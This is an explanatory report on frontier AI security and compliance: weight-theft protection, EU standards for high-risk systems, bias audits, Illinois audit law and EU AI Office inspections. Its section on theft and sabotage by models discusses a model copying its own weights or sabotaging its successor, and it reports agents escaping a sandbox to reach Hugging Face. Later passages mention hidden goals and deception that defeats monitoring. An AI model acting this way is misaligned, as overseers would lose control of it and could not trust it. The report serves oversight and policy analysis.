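The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles for anyone who builds or uses AI systems, from small start-ups to frontier developers. Because it covers such a wide range of organisations, it calls only for "proportionate" protection of confidential weights. Some other provisions are more specific. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets, use separate environments for development, and publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply so that customers can detect tampering. The code recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

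The British government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also builds on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. As its title suggests, it sets a baseline for AI in general, whereas the EU's Code is written for the few models that well-funded thieves would most want to steal.

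China's standard for generative AI services calls for providers to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where it answers users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. An inspector can test this by trying to connect from one environment to the other. The separation makes it harder for someone who breaks into the public service to reach the training data. It protects the weights less, because the service needs its own copy of them to run.

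### State attackers

Nobody yet knows how to write a rule that would reliably stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

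*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of what such protection would involve. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Weights would stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, inside buildings that meet many of the US construction rules for facilities that handle classified information. The draft leaves important questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. If an agency required SL5 today, developers could not yet comply.

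Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave an enclave, and this part of the draft could become a precise rule sooner than the rest. At one megabyte a second, copying the 2 terabytes of N-5 would take about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. The EU's Code mentions limits on output but doesn't set a maximum speed.

A limit is harder to apply to a popular public chatbot, so it better suits models that a developer uses only internally. If N-5 sent its users a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its ordinary answers would add up to 2 terabytes in under six days. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some considering it extremely useful and others thinking it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

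Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a state could steal the methods and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee can reveal such a method in a conversation. Appendix 4 mostly covers weights, and nobody could keep a registry of everyone who understands a method.

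### Confidential computing

Encryption normally stops protecting weights once a computer starts using them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use, with hardware that isolates the data from the rest of the machine and proves which software is running before the key is released. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was the right next step, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

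Confidential computing still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer with 100,000 older chips could argue that it isn't appropriate yet. An inspector would have no agreed test for deciding when it is.

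### Theft and sabotage by models

The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights to an outside server or damage the training of its successor. To counter these threats, it lists sandboxes and checks of the training data for tampering.

Both are hard to evaluate. An inspector can confirm that a sandbox exists, but that doesn't show that it works. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, yet they broke into Hugging Face. A better test would be to put a capable model in the sandbox, tell it to get out and record whether it succeeds, although a stronger model might later find a way out that this one missed. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting hostile material in training data an unsolved research problem.

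Some defences against human insiders also work against models, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights. Background checks don't, because a model has no employment history. A model that writes the company's security software may also have legitimate access to the systems meant to contain it. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for such models.

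## Technical standards for high-risk systems

The security measures in the Code of Practice cover only the most capable general-purpose models. The EU wanted similar detail for the much larger group of AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or marks exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Legislators left the detail to standards bodies, which had completed only one of the main standards by July 2026.

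### How a standard supplies the test

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, the law on toys forbids choking hazards for small children, and the standard specifies that a toy fails if a loose part fits inside a small cylinder. Two inspectors testing the same toy would get the same result, and passing is evidence of safety because the cylinder's size reflects a young child's throat.

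The Commission first requests a standard. Committees of experts draft it, consult the public and approve it. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but must then show by other means that it complies.

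A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. The essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and Article 17 also requires a quality management system. The table draws mainly on Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and a list from Luxembourg's standards office, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

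| Duty | Main standard | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Public consultation ended in July |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and 18283 | Public consultation expected in September |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | None requested | – |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation ended in August |
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development in July |
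| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | EN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | German project entries opened in August |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Public consultation ended in July |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Adopted in July |

The quality management standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, but a standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it. The cybersecurity draft went to public consultation on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

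### Article 15 from statute to draft

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The company must also state its accuracy figures in the instructions for use. An inspector can check that the figures are there and repeat the company's test, but the Act sets no minimum for them. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found no parameters, metrics or thresholds in Article 15.

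The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for ten sets of standards, including one on accuracy and one on robustness. Where applicable, they must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". The Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts is stricter, since it calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But according to Tamponi and colleagues, the request also acknowledges that standards can't cover every purpose, and calls for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. If two makers of X-ray software choose different options, an inspector may be unable to compare their results.

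When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the European bodies had adopted one international document on robustness, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. It covers statistical methods, which measure how far performance falls on altered data; formal methods, which prove mathematically that certain changes can't alter the answer; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement. The overview doesn't specify which a company should use. A later part of the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is a draft methodology for the statistical methods.

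The European standard is further behind. Experts received a working draft of a general "trustworthiness framework" in November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), which described the framework's requirements as "high-level" and "horizontal", meaning that they apply to all kinds of AI. The framework now has separate parts, and Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its project for the robustness part on 4 August 2026, two days after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. DIN's entry for the project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains no draft. An inspector who wanted to test the X-ray software could therefore find methods in international documents, but no European standard for what counts as a pass.

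### Why one number would not work

A single accuracy threshold for all high-risk systems, such as 95%, would be easy to write but a poor test. If ten people in a group of 1,000 have tuberculosis, software that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate and misses every case. The standard would need to set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and the right balance differs between products.

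Robustness is harder because it depends on which changes the system will encounter. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image software. One tested software that recognises kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate tampering, each at three strengths. The other trained tuberculosis software on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured how well the software separated sick patients from healthy ones before and after the change, but neither test could replace the other, because software that resists tampering may still fail on patients from another country.

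They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for particular fields that list the likely problems and suitable tests. The standards bodies would also run a public collection of current methods, and companies could propose additions. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. A small set is easier to maintain, and writing dozens of standards could take many more years. But for accuracy and robustness, a general standard would leave the X-ray company to choose its own test and pass mark. Drafters could start with fields such as medical imaging, where researchers already have tests to adapt.

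### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's first request in May 2023 but missed its deadline of 30 April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, only ten weeks away, which they also missed. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures and a new target of the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation went well, the bodies could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but the bodies could then publish a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

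Meanwhile, the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives the lack of harmonised standards as the main reason for the delay for stand-alone systems.

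The delay can also exempt some systems after it ends. Cooley explains that if a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays materially unchanged. A company could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it for years without applying the standards, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

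*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus only bought time and that its changes are more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also holds for anyone who wants stricter rules. If the robustness standard has no pass mark in December 2027, inspectors will have the same difficulty they would have had in August 2026.

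As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Why the standards are late

People blame three things for the delay: the committee's procedures, industry influence and missing science.

The procedures took time. The committee works by consensus, and it had to write its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness after declining in 2024 to develop them jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. It declined because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European trade union confederation (ETUC, 2024). When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

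Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work. It counted 55% of 143 committee members as representing companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a committee questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The two counts may have classified people differently, but outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

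Membership figures don't show what anyone did in the meetings. Companies could have a motive to keep pass marks out of a standard, but they also want the legal certainty of a finished one. Without minutes, the charge of industry influence is hard to prove or dismiss. The Commission replies that the work needs technical experts from industry, which is a fair reason to include them but not to keep their employers secret.

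The order in which the standards progressed suggests that their subject matter caused much of the delay. In September 2024, ETUC reported that the committee had just adopted the proposal for a quality management standard. The trustworthiness framework had a working draft two months later. Less than two years after that, the quality standard was complete, while the robustness part had barely begun as a separate project. The same committee handled both, so its general procedures and membership can't easily explain the difference. The quality standard was probably easier to finish because it doesn't have to settle how far a system's performance may fall.

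"Missing science" is too broad a description, however. Researchers know how to test X-ray software on images from another hospital, but they can't decide for society how many missed cases are acceptable, and no test covers every kind of high-risk system.

### Management standards and product standards

Inspectors use a management standard to check that a company has a process, and a product standard to check what it sells. Under Article 17, an inspector can ask the X-ray company for its written procedures for testing, handling data and reporting incidents, and check whether staff followed them. The company could pass this inspection even if its software missed a third of tuberculosis cases.

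The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation sets AI policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and improves over time, and outside certifiers can confirm that a company follows it. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. In ISO management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. If recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants and few of them sue, the risk to the company may be small even though the harm is large. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals, but a certificate doesn't show that a company complies with Article 17.

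CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), deals with that problem by covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excluding risks to the organisation. But it requires providers to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One X-ray company might accept missing 5% of cases and another 15%. Both could follow the process correctly, although an inspector might argue that the second had ignored the state of the art, which the draft tells providers to take into account. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, both companies could be presumed to comply with Article 9.

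### The American and British approaches

In the United States, NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility, works out where a system could do harm, chooses ways to measure the danger and then acts on the results. NIST sets no pass marks and doesn't certify companies.

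Legislators can give such a framework legal weight. A 2025 Texas law, for example, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI version of NIST's framework. An official would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a long list of suggestions. NIST also writes early "zero drafts" to give private standards bodies a head start, and runs a programme to measure robustness and performance in fields such as language and vision. The measurement work is more likely to produce product tests.

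The UK has no equivalent of Articles 9 to 15, but its national standards body, BSI, still belongs to CEN. Members generally have to adopt European standards unchanged as national ones, so a British company may soon be able to buy a British edition of the EU's AI standards. The AI Standards Hub, a UK catalogue, already lists British editions of some earlier European documents. Following the EU's AI standards could help a company sell in the EU or show a customer that it takes care, but it would give no presumption of compliance in Britain.

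| Instrument | What an agency can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Whether the provider has and follows quality procedures | Whether the system works well |
| Draft EN 18228 | Whether the provider set risk criteria and judged the system by them | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company runs an AI management system | Whether it meets the EU's legal duties |
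| NIST framework | Whether the company's records match its claims to follow the advice | What level of risk is acceptable |
| Planned robustness standard | Nothing yet | The method and the pass mark |

None of these comes close to the numerical pass marks in China's standard for chatbots.

### Whether good processes make safe products

The best argument for management standards is that they work where nobody can measure the outcome. No one has a test for whether a recruiter will notice that software has wrongly rejected a candidate, but an inspector can check that the recruiter received training and has the power to overrule the software. The records these standards require also let an investigator find out later who knew about a fault and when.

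Studies of pollution give this argument some support. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared American factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories elsewhere. Toxic releases fell more in the states with planning laws, even though those laws mostly didn't require companies to carry out the plans. The effect seemed to fade after about six years. A certificate alone is weaker evidence of good environmental performance. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that factories certified under the environmental management standard ISO 14001 differed in how seriously they applied it, and that the more serious ones had better environmental results.

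The worst failures occur when a company deceives its certifier. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German certifier approved its quality system under EU medical device law. The firm hid the silicone before the certifier's visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing. The EU's Court of Justice later held that, under the law at the time, certifiers had no general duty to examine implants or make unannounced visits. A laboratory test of a few implants could have revealed the wrong silicone even if the paperwork looked good.

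A standard for the X-ray software could require both kinds of check. It could leave training and complaints to the company's procedures, but require the software to find a minimum share of tuberculosis cases at each of three hospitals that supplied no training data. It would also have to set the number of patients tested. If the software finds 85 of 100 confirmed cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 91%. If it finds 850 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 83% to 87%, and two inspectors would be much less likely to disagree about whether it had met an 80% minimum.

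## Audits and inspections

A safety rule has little effect unless someone outside the company checks that it is followed. Private auditors and government officials share this work, and both have only just begun doing it for frontier AI.

### What makes an audit

In an audit, an outsider compares what a company does or claims with an existing standard. A full audit has five parts: a criterion to judge against, evidence, the auditor's independence from the company, a stated level of assurance (how far readers can rely on the conclusion), and a published opinion. When accountants audit a company's yearly accounts, for example, the criterion is a set of accounting rules and the evidence includes invoices and bank records.

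People often use "audit" loosely for other kinds of checking.

| Activity | Question | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, or how does it tend to behave? | The developer or an outsider | A score or description |
| Red-team exercise | Can a skilled attacker get past the safeguards? | Testers who act as attackers | A list of weaknesses |
| Audit | Did the company meet a set standard? | An independent auditor | An opinion |
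| Government inspection | Did the company break the law? | Officials with legal powers | A finding that can lead to an order or a fine |

An evaluation can supply evidence for an audit. For example, N-5 scored 62 out of 200 in an evaluation. An auditor could confirm that score from the logs, then check whether Larkfield ran the test before release, as it promised in its framework.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

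New York City has enforced an unusually detailed audit rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The city's rule, *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, specifies two calculations:

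- selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed
- impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a retailer's software selects 240 of 600 men and 124 of 400 women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 31%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.31 ÷ 0.40 = 0.775. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

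Any two auditors with the same spreadsheet would get 0.775, but the retailer has some choice about what data goes into it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, allows an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same software, as long as the retailer contributes its own. If the software selected 4,512 of 9,400 men and 3,572 of 7,600 women at the other employers, adding the retailer's data would give pooled rates of 47.5% and 46.2%. The ratio would rise to 0.97, even though the retailer's own results hadn't changed.

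Ratios for small groups can also mislead. In one of the city's own worked examples, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's numbers and the reason for leaving it out.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

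### What the city's precision achieved

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to get an audit. The researchers call cases like these "null compliance", where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or was never covered.

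Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The researchers point out that a discrimination case could cost an employer much more, which gives the employer a reason not to publish its audit.

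In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

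Two groups of inspectors read the same files and reached very different findings, even though the law's central calculation is exact. The department's procedures are a more likely explanation than the calculation, since its staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The precise formula made the published ratios easier for researchers and applicants to compare. But it couldn't be used to determine which employers owed an audit or how much bias was too much. The city could fix the first problem cheaply by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such software and, if it claims the law doesn't apply to it, why. Failing to file the declaration would then be a violation, and a clerk could check for it.

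### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The table compares the bill's text with the five parts of an audit.

| Part | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
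| Criterion | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, model reports and related duties | How much non-compliance is too much |
| Evidence | Access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted documents | What counts as necessary |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | The developer still chooses and pays the auditor |
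| Assurance | No stated level | How thorough the audit must be |
| Opinion | A report signed by the lead auditor; the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it | When the auditor must finish |

A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Its duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work immediately would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

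Skadden says the audit covers the developer's obligations under the Act. The Illinois General Assembly's wording is narrower, since it refers to the requirements of "this Section". The disclosure statement, whistleblower protections and deadline for incident reports are in other sections. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own plan for handling incidents, but might not have to check whether it reported an incident to the state within 72 hours.

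The phrase "substantially complied" could cause more disputes. Suppose Larkfield kept 38 of the 40 promises in its framework, but published one document late and released N-5 without finishing the test of whether it could help with biological weapons. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, while another might say that the missing test outweighs everything else. The auditor must describe "material deviations", so readers should at least learn about the missing test. The Act could prevent the dispute by listing failures that always rule out substantial compliance, such as releasing a model before completing a promised test.

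State officials may see less than the auditor did. The developer must send them the redacted report, and the Act also refers to access "with redactions" when they request the auditor's report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions don't explain how.

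An audit of this kind is mostly a compliance review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework would reduce the risk if the company followed it. A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance review every year. The Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, but the Act sets no standard for judging those controls.

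### Clause-by-clause checks in China

China's assessments of generative AI services use a more complete list of criteria. In 2024, TC260 published a technical document that it later developed into the national standard for these services. Under this document, the assessor records "complies", "does not comply" or "not applicable" for each clause of the requirements, with evidence or reasons.

Much of the evidence consists of ordinary records. To check one source of training data, an assessor would:

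1. find out whether the provider bought the data, downloaded it under an open licence, collected it or got it from users
2. ask for the matching contract, licence, collection record or user authorisation
3. check that the document covers the data the provider actually used

Two assessors with the same records should usually agree, and they reach a separate conclusion for each clause, so an overall finding of "substantially compliant" can't hide a serious failure. But the provider may carry out the assessment itself, with three of its own managers signing the report, and it doesn't have to publish the result. The assessment therefore has a strong criterion and detailed evidence, but it lacks the independence and published opinion of a full audit.

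### What an auditor could attest to today

An auditor of N-5 would find that some claims lack a criterion and others lack obtainable evidence.

| Claim | Is there a criterion? | Can an auditor get the evidence now? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers all ten topics | Yes, the Act's list | Yes, by reading it |
| Larkfield ran its 200-problem test before release | Yes, the framework | Yes, from logs and release records |
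| Customers use the same version that Larkfield tested | Yes | Yes, with deeper access and more time |
| Larkfield has no undisclosed large training run | Yes, once a rule defines "large" | Not reliably |
| The safeguards are strong enough | No agreed level | Partly, from red-team results |
| N-5 has no hidden goal | No agreed test | No |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | No legal limit | Only rough estimates |

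A careful auditor could sign only the first three claims. Customers may misread "substantially complied" as "safe". *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these limits explicit. Its cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates in the last column are its forecasts from January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment from the start.

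| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
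| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff and checks that the audited model is the one the company sells. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It acknowledges that in some other fields, AAL-1 work wouldn't be considered thorough enough to call an audit.

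Illinois would apparently accept either level. The Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so a developer could pay less by skipping its first audit than by commissioning a thorough one. If the auditor had to state the level in the report, readers could at least tell a three-week review from a six-month one.

A yearly audit can also become outdated quickly. A developer may change N-5's filters or connect it to new tools the week after the auditor signs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. It also warns against judging a whole company by an audit of its best-behaved product, because the company may be using a riskier model internally.

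### Access and independence

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each of these resources helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far the auditors could see inside a model, how many queries they could make and how large the auditors were.

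The value of deeper access to a model depended on the task. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than deeper access for measuring a gap between two groups, as in a bias audit. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive for catching a developer that had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. One layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit for detecting lies by four large language models. When the lies were of a kind that the auditing network hadn't seen in training, a larger network helped, but deeper access didn't always.

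These results suggest that an auditor and a company can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as extra queries for less access. They are a weaker guide to how much access an auditor of N-5 would need, because the first two tasks used small classifiers and the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor often wouldn't have.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how narrow access can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Their findings were valuable, but the investigation wasn't an audit because it didn't measure OpenAI's conduct against a set standard.

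Evaluators' right to publish is also in dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). In September 2026, the heads of both companies said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their offices. Experts replied by setting conditions in a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company can see more, but they may find it harder to stay independent of its staff.

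Money can weaken an auditor's independence even if nobody pays for a particular result. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the auditors in the Enron and Wirecard scandals depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist AI auditor could easily end up in the same position. The paper proposes limits on people moving between auditors and developers, other ways of paying auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

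Critics have also attacked the political independence of some evaluators, citing their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such ties don't show that a finding is wrong. Disclosing them, along with the test methods, would let readers judge the evidence.

### External evaluators in the EU

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must test their models and also have independent outsiders test them. The outsiders examine the model but don't have to decide whether the company kept its promises, so this testing is not an audit. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good security, and the company must give them adequate access, information and time.

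According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition, a company can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model the company has already assessed. The second is when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

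The second exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it. Larkfield might advertise for 20 business days, offer a low fee, insist on approving every publication, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. An inspector could easily check the dates but would have to judge whether the terms were fair. The AI Office could simplify that judgment by publishing standard terms and a list of qualified evaluators. Larkfield would then qualify for the exemption only if everyone on the list had declined those terms.

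The term "adequate access" needs similar detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from ordinary queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. The paper links these levels to terms the Code already uses, such as "best practice" and "state of the art". If the AI Office adopted such a scale, two inspectors could more easily agree on whether Larkfield had given its evaluators enough access.

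### The EU AI Office

Government inspectors can have powers that no private auditor has. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU gives its inspectors strong powers in a law written for AI models.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | AI Act | Agreement with each developer | Formally voluntary framework |
| Power to demand access | Yes | No | None under the framework |
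| Standard for judging a model | The Act, with the Code as one way to comply | None in law | Unpublished |
| Formal penalty | Fines and limits on sale | None | None under the framework |

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is also punishable (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum penalty in the American states.

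Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider complies when documents aren't enough to establish this. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can ask for source code. But the Act's articles on these powers don't provide for unannounced visits to a provider's offices, so officials depend heavily on what the provider hands over.

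The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests suggest that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, an EU representative appointed, and either the Code signed or another way to comply. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on others' models.

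In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and, according to Uuk, about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Office has so far mostly asked companies for information about themselves. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

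Staffing limits how many evaluations the Office can run itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people four months, the unit could complete at most 18 a year, even if it did nothing else. That might be enough to examine each leading developer once, but not to check every new model. The unit could rerun a few important tests for each developer, without announcing in advance which ones, and use outside experts for the rest.

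### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that voluntary testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In some projects, government testers have also seen models' written reasoning and internal documents.

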